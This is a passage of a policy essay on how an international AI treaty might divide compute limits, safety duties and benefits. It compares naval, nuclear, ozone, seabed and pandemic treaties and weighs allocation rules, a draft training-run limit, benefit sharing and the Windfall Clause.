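Using a model that stays on its developer's machines is most like importing reactor fuel, while getting a frontier model's weights is more like buying an enrichment plant. A country that leads in AI could therefore offer others the use of its models but refuse to hand over the weights. But other countries will probably give up less for access that can end overnight, as it did for Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

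In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. They mainly meant inspections and safety standards. An AI treaty that copied only those functions would leave out the technology sharing that helped persuade states to accept IAEA inspectors.

### A delay, a fund and a trade ban

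The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. People used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, but a growing Chinese or Indian refrigerator industry could have undone their cuts.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, provided they used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. The average American used more than a kilogram. A developing country would lose the extra time if its consumption rose above the limit, whereas the 1992 climate convention relied on fixed lists of countries.

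China and India still refused to join, because substitutes would cost their factories money. So in 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching. If a factory in India had to replace its machines to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund could pay for the new machines. Rich countries offered $160 million for the first three years, and up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and decisions need a majority of each group.

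The treaty also penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in CFCs with them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a vote that binds all of them, so they don't need a new treaty each time the science changes.

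Scientists have used atmospheric measurements to detect cheating on the Montreal Protocol. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. An AI agreement could not rely on this method, because atmospheric instruments cannot detect a secret training run.

The ozone problem was also easier than AI in other ways. Chemical companies found affordable substitutes, and no country needed CFCs to win a war. But a handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and even fewer make advanced AI chips, so a ban on selling chips to countries outside the agreement could have real force. It would have the most force against states that can't make their own chips and the least against the United States.

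### Mining technology that companies refused to hand over

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed to be the "common heritage of mankind". Only a few companies, mostly from rich countries, had the technology to collect them. Developing countries wanted a share of the profits and a chance to mine for themselves.

The convention created an international authority with its own mining company, called the Enterprise. A private company that wanted to mine had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The authority would then choose which part to keep for the Enterprise or for developing countries. This is like sharing a cake fairly by having one child cut and the other choose.

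A fair choice of sites would be of little use to the Enterprise without the technology to mine them, so the convention required private miners to sell it their technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy an equivalent on the open market. The convention also limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

President Reagan refused to sign, and the United States was one of four countries that voted against the text, while 130 voted for it. Britain and West Germany also stayed out. Western governments objected to forcing companies to give up technology they had developed and to subsidising their future competitor. Refusing did not shut them out of seabed mining, because they had passed laws of their own to license it. Developing countries had won the vote but could not make the owners of the technology take part.

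Governments rewrote the terms in 1994, before they took effect. The new agreement kept the reserved sites but dropped the compulsory transfer and the production limits, and it required the Enterprise to obtain technology on the market or through joint ventures. Germany, Japan and Britain then joined. The United States got most of the changes it wanted, but the Senate never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

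Three decades after the revision, nobody had begun commercial mining, so developing countries had gained almost nothing from the profits they fought over. The dispute counts against the hope that states will agree more easily on sharing gains that don't exist yet. Although nobody in 1982 knew how large the profits would be, everyone knew which countries had the technology. The same is largely true of AI. American officials can guess that a duty to share frontier technology would fall mostly on American companies, which would probably fight it in Congress, as the mining industry did.

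### Viruses in return for vaccines

In the trade behind the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, which members adopted in May 2025, developing countries can offer samples and genetic sequences of new viruses. Researchers need one or the other to design a vaccine. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in 2021, and other countries responded by banning flights from the region.

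Participating manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic and reserve another 10% for the WHO at cost, according to *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026). A company that made a billion doses would donate at least 100 million and reserve another 100 million for the WHO at cost, and these amounts would rise with production.

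None of this applies yet, because countries can't ratify the agreement until they finish an annex on how to share viruses and benefits. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. African countries want governments to keep control of virus data and manufacturers to sign binding contracts before seeing it. The European Union prefers several routes to the data, including open databases. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to", Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026).

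The two sides may be closer than this exchange suggests. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) found that both models include legally binding contracts. The models differ in when the duties begin and who controls the data. The EU worries that a full contract at the start of research would slow scientists and burden small companies.

The order of events in the Covid-19 pandemic explains why developing countries care so much about timing. Scientists in China released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and companies began designing vaccines within days. The first doses arrived in most rich countries about eleven months later. Once the sequence was public, neither China nor a poorer country in its position could have withdrawn it to demand better terms.

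Access to viruses may be weak leverage even with a contract. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that a company can often get the same virus from another source, and that tracing which sequence went into which product may be impractical. It proposes enforcing vaccine sharing when governments authorise and buy vaccines, because manufacturers need their approval at that point. The argument applies well to AI, since nobody can remove a Kenyan worker's labels from a trained model or determine exactly what those labels contributed, but a government can still set conditions before the model goes on sale.

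Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators made some progress in September but did not reach consensus. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, WHO announced in *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the talks in January 2025.

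### Why some unequal deals lasted

| Treaty | Shares over time | When benefits came | Cost of leaving or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Fixed ratio | At once | Low at first |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Two fixed classes | Technology early, disarmament only promised | High for most states |
| Montreal Protocol | Limits that members can tighten | Early, as factories switched | High |
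| Seabed regime of 1982 | Fixed rules for splitting sites | Only promised | Low for states with technology |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Percentage of production | Only promised | None yet |

Some fixed shares have lasted. Japan rejected its naval ratio after 12 years, but the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has held for more than half a century, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. This is probably because leaving the NPT has worse consequences. A member can leave with only three months' notice, less than Japan had to give, but a non-nuclear state that left could lose its nuclear fuel supply and face sanctions or even an attack. Japan lost very little in 1934, and its leaders underestimated the later burden of a naval arms race.

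An adjustable share gives a dissatisfied state a reason to stay, because it can hope for better terms. If the Washington treaty had let Japan's ratio rise with the size of its economy, Japanese moderates could have offered their critics the prospect of a higher ratio. But adjustment also gives states more occasions to quarrel. The Montreal Protocol limited this problem because almost all its adjustments tightened limits, and a fund helped pay for them. Changing two rivals' shares of compute would be harder, because a larger share for one would mean a smaller share for the other.

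A clearer pattern is that the longest disputes have been over promised benefits that depended on what powerful states or companies would do later, such as disarmament, seabed profits and pandemic vaccines. China and India, by contrast, joined the Montreal Protocol once there was money to replace machines. But a recipient may take early benefits and then stop cooperating. The protocol's Multilateral Fund reduced this risk by paying for individual projects over many years, much as the leader in Stafford and Trager's model hands over one discovery at a time.

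Five cases are too few to separate these causes reliably. The Montreal Protocol had early benefits, adjustable limits and a costly exit, but also cheap substitutes and no military rivalry. It might have succeeded with only some of these advantages.

The penalty for leaving is the hardest feature to reproduce in an AI agreement. The United States and its allies could cut off a small country's chips if it broke an agreement, much as nuclear suppliers can withhold fuel. No country could do this to the United States, and China is building its own chip industry partly to protect itself from such a cutoff. Fear of the race that would follow a withdrawal would have to keep these two countries in an agreement, as it does for the players in Stafford and Trager's model. American and British leaders expected to win a race in 1936, so they did not fear one.

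## Which allocation rules could attract agreement

A rule for dividing compute, safety burdens or gains has to satisfy governments that want different things, and it also has to make AI safer. Past disputes suggest five tests for such a rule:

- Does every party whose consent is essential prefer the rule to no deal?
- Can people defend it on more than one principle of fairness? If not, it will look like a victory for whichever side holds that principle.
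- Can each side check that the others are complying?
- Will it survive a shift in power, as Japan's naval ratio of 1922 did not?
- Does it reduce the danger from AI? Governments will happily accept a rule that requires nothing of them.

Limits on compute need the consent of the United States and China from the start. They also need the consent of any other country once frontier developers could move there.

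### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. A leader with 4% of the world's people holds 70, a follower with 17% holds 15, and the rest of the world, with 79%, holds the other 15. These numbers are invented but resemble those for the United States, China and everyone else. All three agree to cut the total to 80 units, so they only have to decide how to divide them.

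| Rule | Leader | Follower | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held today | 70 | 15 | 15 |
| Historical shares | 56 | 12 | 12 |
| Equal shares per head | 3.2 | 13.6 | 63.2 |
| Even blend of the two | 29.6 | 12.8 | 37.6 |
| Blend with 10% weight on population | 50.7 | 12.2 | 17.1 |
| Equal ceilings for leader and follower | 34 | 34 | 12 |

Under historical shares, every party gives up a fifth of its compute. The leader would probably sign. The follower would refuse if it expected to catch up, because the rule would fix the leader's compute at nearly five times the follower's. The rest of the world could object that the leading country gets about 90 times as much compute per person as it does. But its refusal would do little harm as long as few frontier developers could work there.

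Equal shares per person would require the leading country to switch off 95% of its chips, so it would immediately leave the negotiations. The other two countries would sign.

Under the even blend, the leader would still lose 58% of its compute, while the rest of the world could more than double its own. The leader would accept this only if it thought racing was extremely dangerous.

The follower's own allowance barely changes across these three rules, from 12 to 13.6 units. The follower cares much more about the leader's allowance. It would have about a fifth as much compute as the leader under historical shares, more than two-fifths under the even blend, and over four times as much under equal shares per head. If China is in a similar position, it would benefit from a rule based on population mainly because the American share would shrink.

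A small weight on population is more promising. With a weight of 6%, the rest of the world would keep its 15 units, and the leader would give up only about 3 units more than under historical shares. A weight of 10% would let the rest of the world's holdings grow slightly. Supporters could appeal to both existing holdings and equality between people. But the follower would gain almost nothing, so it could still object to being permanently in second place.

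Equal shares per head would also be more realistic if parties could rent out unused allowances, much as countries could trade emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol. The rest of the world could keep running its 15 units and rent the other 48.2 to the leader, which would then have 51.4. Most chips would stay where they are, but the leader would pay poorer countries for permission to run them, which is in effect a side payment. Congress would have to accept annual payments to foreigners for the use of chips that Americans already own, and China could bid for the same allowances.

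### Equal ceilings and limits on growth

The American and Chinese governments have each defended some form of equality, so equal ceilings do well on the fairness test. The ceiling would also stay the same whichever country was ahead. But its level is hard to choose. At 34 units, the leader has to give up more than half its compute while the follower may more than double its own. At 70 units, nobody has to cut anything, but if the follower catches up, the world's total rises from 100 to 155. And if chip controls keep the follower at 15 units, it can't use the rest of its allowance under either ceiling.

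A common limit on growth avoids cuts. It could be a percentage or a fixed amount, and the choice matters a great deal. Both limits below let the world's compute grow to about 250 units over five years.

| Holdings after five years | Leader | Follower | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone may grow by 20% a year | 174 | 37 | 37 |
| Everyone may add 10 units a year | 120 | 65 | 65 |

The percentage limit preserves historical shares while the total rises, so the leader's advantage over the follower grows from 55 units to 137. Under equal additions, the leader stays 55 units ahead, but the follower goes from having about a fifth as much compute as the leader to more than half as much. The leader can say it gave up nothing it owned, and the follower can say the two now have the same right to build. Of the formulas for dividing compute, equal additions seem the most likely to satisfy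 both, provided the follower can buy or make the chips.

Equal additions may also be easier to verify than a cap on existing stocks, because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips and inspectors could count the chips as they leave. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that monitoring new chips is not enough, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, even if they are a small fraction of the world's total.

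Every rule of this kind weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 240 units of compute to train today would take 80 next year. A cap that looked strict at signing would soon allow the models it was meant to prevent, unless the parties kept lowering it or also restricted research.

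### A limit on training runs

Governments could instead limit the size of each training run and let every country keep its chips. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems that use more than an agreed amount of computation. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much more detailed treaty.

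Under their draft, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, slightly less than some near-frontier models of 2025 required. Smaller training runs would need approval and monitoring only if they exceeded 10²² calculations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could enter. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² calculations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster would be of little use for training a forbidden model.

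The leader could keep all 70 of its units and continue selling access to existing models, so it would lose less under the draft than under a rule that shut down most of its data centres. The training limit is also the same for everyone. But the leader would lose its ability to build the best models, and Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They accept this because they think racing to build superintelligence could lead to human extinction. A government that considers the danger small would have little reason to sign.

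The draft would give China something it has long wanted by giving sales of AI chips between members a presumption of approval, although this would not oblige the United States to sell. Transfers of chipmaking machines, however, would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so the American government could keep China from buying them. The draft also restricts research on making better AI chips. China could therefore end up with more foreign chips but less chance of catching up in making its own.

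Scher and colleagues justify the difference by pointing out that AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce them for many years. If China left the agreement after buying chips, its advantage would fade much sooner than if it had bought the machines to make them. This is a good reason for the United States to offer chips before machines, but it will not satisfy a Chinese government that wants independence from foreign suppliers.

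The draft allots no total to any country, but the question of shares could still arise. One clause lets the two leaders limit the world's annual production of AI chips to stop any country from stockpiling, but it includes no formula for dividing the chips among countries. If they did set a limit, negotiators would again have to choose among historical shares, population and equal additions.

### Who runs the draft treaty

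An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Each would have a veto, and the two would pay for the regular budget. Other countries could join the Council later if its members agreed.

This arrangement suits the two states whose consent matters most, but it fits badly with developing countries' demand for a voice. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medical model with slightly more than 10²² calculations would need written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, unless the project had a special exemption. In return, Brazil could buy and run AI chips, which countries outside the agreement could not normally do. Scher and colleagues present this as an incentive to join, though a Brazilian official might answer that Brazil can already buy chips.

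The inspection rules would also treat the two leaders differently from other countries. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site would need the Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory, while a country such as Brazil could not. Each leader would partly make up for the other's veto with its own spies and satellites, and the treaty's technical staff would have to give both leaders everything they learned. The draft also allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that people may see this as unfair.

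Counting chips would be easier than proving what they had been used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of compute accounting in which a data centre would record every job its chips ran, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the jobs to check the records. If the records were accurate and accounted for nearly all the available chip time, too little would be left for a forbidden training run. But the inspectors would have to repeat the jobs in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, and building one would be very difficult.

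The draft would reduce risk far more than a cap on each country's chips alone, because it also bans research into more efficient training. But it works best if existing models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would also have to control the use of a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. By September 2026, Amodei thought AI had already begun to speed up its own development. Once running a model is dangerous in itself, the danger depends partly on how many copies a country can run, and therefore on its total compute. Governments will find it harder to avoid dividing up the chips the longer they wait to limit training.

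### Duties that rise with capability

Safety duties could instead depend on a model's capabilities, regardless of where its developer is based, as Ana Palacio suggests in her proposal for an AI Paris Agreement. For example, a company whose model could help someone attack a power grid might have to let evaluators test the model, protect it against theft and delay its release until the company had fixed the problem.

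Duties such as safety testing are easy to defend when they fall on whoever develops dangerous AI systems. They put the burden on those who create the danger, who can usually also pay, and the agreement doesn't have to list which countries have these duties. The country leading in AI might object that its companies would carry most of the burden at first, but those companies already do some of this testing.

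Measuring capability is difficult. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base their limits on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it. If models are tested after training instead, inspectors need to know that the model they are testing is the one the company uses. According to Scher and Thiergart, some Nvidia chips have a protected mode that could help by running only code that both sides had approved, without revealing the model to the inspectors. But existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. The science of testing models is also still immature.

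These duties would probably do more to prevent misuse than to slow a race. Two countries could meet every requirement and still compete to build stronger systems as fast as possible. Agreement is easier because neither country gives up its chance of winning, but much of the danger remains.

### Matching pledges

Under pledge and review, which the Paris Agreement uses, each state writes its own commitment, so no state has to accept a rule it dislikes. But governments would probably leave any limit on frontier development out of their commitments.

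Countries could pledge more if their pledges were conditional. Suppose the United States offers to wait up to 60 days before using any new model for AI research, if China waits as long, and China offers up to 40 days on the same condition. Both then wait 40 days. Each can offer a long delay without fear of having to wait longer than its rival. Economists have proposed a similar rule for carbon prices, under which all countries commit to the lowest price that any of them offers.

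Matching pledges would still need inspectors, since a country that secretly ignored its own pledge would gain an advantage. Equal waits may also affect countries unequally if one depends more on AI to do its research. But each government would choose its own offer, which would make the result harder to portray as a humiliation.

The table applies the five tests to all these rules. The entries are judgments, and better inspections or greater fear of AI would change several of them.

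| Rule | Would both leading states accept? | More than one fairness principle? | Can others check it? | Survives shifts in power? | Reduces danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical shares | China doubtful | Yes | Mostly | No | For a time |
| Equal shares per head | No | Weakly | Mostly | Yes | For a time |
| Small weight on population | China doubtful | Yes | Mostly | Partly | For a time |
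| Equal ceilings | United States doubtful | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Only if low |
| Equal additions | Possibly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | A little |
| Limit on training runs | Only if both fear a race | Yes | With difficulty | Partly | Most |
| Duties by capability | Probably | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mainly misuse |
| Matching pledges | Probably | Yes | Depends on the pledge | Yes | Depends on the lowest offer |

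The rules that the two leaders would accept most easily would reduce the danger less than a strict limit on training would. Governments that want a stricter rule may have to offer something else along with it.

### Three things to share

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025): sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished AI systems, and sharing the profits.

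Countries could share resources such as compute, data and training for engineers. Several could own a computing centre together, as European countries jointly run the CERN physics laboratory. Sharing resources suits a country such as India that wants to develop its own models, but it also carries the greatest risk of spreading dangerous abilities.

Access is easier to provide. A company could charge less for its models in poorer countries, or a government could lend foreign customers the money to buy them. That might be all a hospital in Malawi needs, but it could lose access as suddenly as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026.

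Money gives recipients the most choice. Malawi, for example, could spend it on electricity, which might help its people more than access to a chatbot would. A proposed "AI Growth Bond" would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. But money alone gives a country no say in how companies develop AI, and setting up a system to collect and distribute it would be difficult.

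None of these would affect China in the same way as Malawi. China has its own chatbots and plenty of money, so it would value more computing power most, which is also the benefit most likely to change the balance of power. The United States can be generous to most of the world without giving up much strategic advantage, but not to China, the country whose consent it most needs.

Clare, Manning and Dennis, who summarised the GovAI report under the same title, say one obstacle is that benefit sharing may be redundant. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of using advanced models is falling quickly. A promise of cheap access is worth little in negotiations if the recipient expects to get that access anyway. Access to models that companies do not sell publicly, or to chips during a shortage, would be worth more.

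Dependence is another obstacle. A country that leads in AI, such as the United States or China, might share it because it could later gain influence by threatening to stop. Recipients such as Kenya would see that influence as a danger.

Sharing can also make a race less tempting. Suppose the winner gets 100 units and the loser gets nothing, and skipping a safety test raises one side's chance of winning by five percentage points. Skipping the test is then worth 5 units to that side. If both sides have promised to give the loser 30 of the 100 units, winning is worth only 40 units more than losing, and skipping the test is worth only 2. The promise gives each side more reason to be careful, but only if each believes that the winner will share.

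### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise, before they know whether they will become enormously rich, to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity.

The payments would work like a progressive income tax. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output. It would give 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It pays nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the next slice and $464 billion on the rest. The total is about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profits.

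The promise costs little at first because the company will probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning such profits, and estimated that the promise would cost it about $650 million after discounting future payments. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave about $414 million in comparable dollars.

World output is now well above $100 trillion, so a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $100 billion. In August 2026, even Anthropic's annualized revenue was below that level, so the clause would pay Malawi nothing now. Leading companies also have a better idea of their chances of earning that much than they did in 2019, so the promise may already seem more expensive to them.

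Companies might still gain from signing a windfall clause. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models firms that compete to develop transformative AI and can choose to join the clause. In the model, firms benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios and join more often when competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are. This supports using the clause to make a race safer, but the results depend on firms believing one another's promises.

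A court might not be able to enforce such a promise. A company could sell its best technology to a firm that had never signed, or shift its profits to one. If it refused to pay, judges might order compensation far below what it had promised, because nobody could prove how much the technology would eventually earn. Breaking the contract might then be cheaper than keeping it. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise the danger of evasion and expect careful drafting to solve only part of it.

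Governments could tax the profits instead. A tax would cover companies that refused to sign the clause, but most tax money stays in the country that collects it. O'Keefe and colleagues see international distribution as a main advantage of their clause. A treaty could combine taxation with international distribution by requiring each leading state to send part of its AI tax revenue abroad.

The amount would depend on how well governments can collect their share. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) models how productive AI would have to become to pay for a transfer worth 11% of American economic output. In the model, better tax collection greatly reduces the technical progress needed. AI has to make automated tasks about 5.6 times as productive as before if the government captures about 15% of the income from AI, but 3.2 times if it captures 33%.

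An international transfer could be much smaller. By Nayebi's formula, funding a transfer of 1% of American output, or roughly $300 billion a year, would require AI to make automated tasks only about 1.15 times as productive, even at the lower rate of capture. This assumes the government sends all that income abroad. American voters would probably want to spend much of it at home, particularly if some of them had lost their jobs to AI.

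### How to make a promise to share credible

A benefit that a country has already received is safer than a promised one, which is the advantage of delivering chips to a regional pool. A country could also receive shares in AI companies now instead of a promise of future profits. A company generally can't withhold dividends from one shareholder while paying the others. But the company's home government could freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

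Splitting a deal into small exchanges reduces what each side loses if the other breaks its promise. Suppose the United States offers China 10 units of chips over five years in return for a limit on training. If all the chips arrived at the start, China could then break the limit, and if they were all due at the end, China would have to comply for five years without knowing whether the United States would deliver. If 2 units arrive each year after inspectors confirm that China has complied, neither side can lose more than about a year's worth of the deal. Each side's share of the total stays the same, but the deal is much easier to accept.

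A deposit could help too. The United States might place money with a neutral bank and lose it if it stopped deliveries without a reason the treaty allowed. The deposit would have to be larger than the gain from cheating. That is easy to arrange when the gain comes from cutting off a poor country's access to a chatbot, but no deposit would be large enough to outweigh a decisive military advantage.

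None of these methods would bind a state that became so powerful that nobody could punish it, because it could stop paying and ignore every court. A rival may therefore want benefits that preserve some of its own power, such as chips, defensive technology or a veto over how the leading state uses its strongest systems. The leading state will be more reluctant to offer these than money.

### What the public would accept

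Governments also need voters' support, or at least public tolerance. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and was either national or international.

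Safety had the largest effect on which proposals people chose. In the seven countries combined, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preferences for government control and international rules were about a quarter as strong. The safety preference was especially strong in the United States, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance.

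The results by country are less encouraging for a treaty. People in five countries preferred international to national rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, and these are the two countries whose participation matters most. Both publics might still accept a treaty, since even the less popular options received favourable ratings on average. An American president could probably defend an agreement more easily as a safety measure than as a step towards international government. Support for international rules was stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or in policing, although military limits are among the hardest to verify.

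The survey had no question about how countries should divide the costs. The political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve tested how the division of costs affects support for climate agreements in a 2013 experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Support rose when an agreement cost less, included more countries, divided costs by a familiar principle of fairness and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. The pattern was similar in all four countries.

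If the same is true of AI, broad membership could help leaders win domestic support for a treaty even if the additional members have few chips. That would give the United States and China some reason to pay for other countries' participation. But people may judge a treaty with a military rival differently from a climate agreement, and no comparable experiment in China supports the conclusion.

### Combining limits with access

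Several proposals put safety rules and access in the same agreement. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) suggests a "Roadmap" under the United Nations. One part would create common tests for frontier models. Another would connect regional computing centres and share data in many languages, with a voluntary fund or a system of credits to support access. Developing countries would therefore have something to gain from an agreement that also dealt with the dangers of the strongest models.

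Funding is the proposal's weakest point, because a voluntary fund can remain empty while the testing rules take effect. The UN Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue also cannot produce binding results, so governments would have to turn the Roadmap into a treaty elsewhere or agree to change the Dialogue's purpose.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets strict limits and gives countries strong reasons to join, but the main benefit it offers is permission to buy and use chips. A government that can't afford chips gains little from this. Adding a funded compute pool would help, as would giving countries other than the two leading ones a vote on rules that affect their own training runs. The two leading countries could keep their veto over changes to the most dangerous thresholds.

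Another package could let the leader and the follower each add 10 units of compute a year if they obey the same limit on training runs and admit inspectors on the same terms. Each year, both would first have to deliver 1 of their 10 units to regional pools in other countries. After five years, the pools would have received 10 units, two-thirds as much as the rest of the world held at the start. Inspectors at the chip factories could check the deliveries before releasing the two countries' own chips, so other countries would receive compute while the limits are in force.

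The United States would keep its existing lead in units of compute, and its inspectors would gain access to Chinese data centres. China would be able to buy more chips and would no longer face a fixed ratio. Other countries would receive machines they could control. A term of four or five years would let all of them renegotiate the numbers, and a small automatic increase in the pools' share would protect poorer countries if the next talks stalled.

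The United States would find it hardest to relax chip controls while China's share of compute rises, but it might agree if it feared an uncontrolled race or expected the controls to stop working. China would find it hardest to admit inspectors and stop its largest training runs while still behind, and it might refuse if it expected a breakthrough. The package gives both governments more reasons to sign, but it cannot make a government that expects to win a race prefer a limit.

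The payment to other countries is the least secure part of the package, though it does the most to make the package fair to most of the world. The United States and China could later agree to keep the 2 units a year for themselves, and each would gain. The pools' users could complain, but they could not stop the two leaders from training models or buying chips. They would have real leverage only if the leaders needed them to turn away companies trying to escape the limits.
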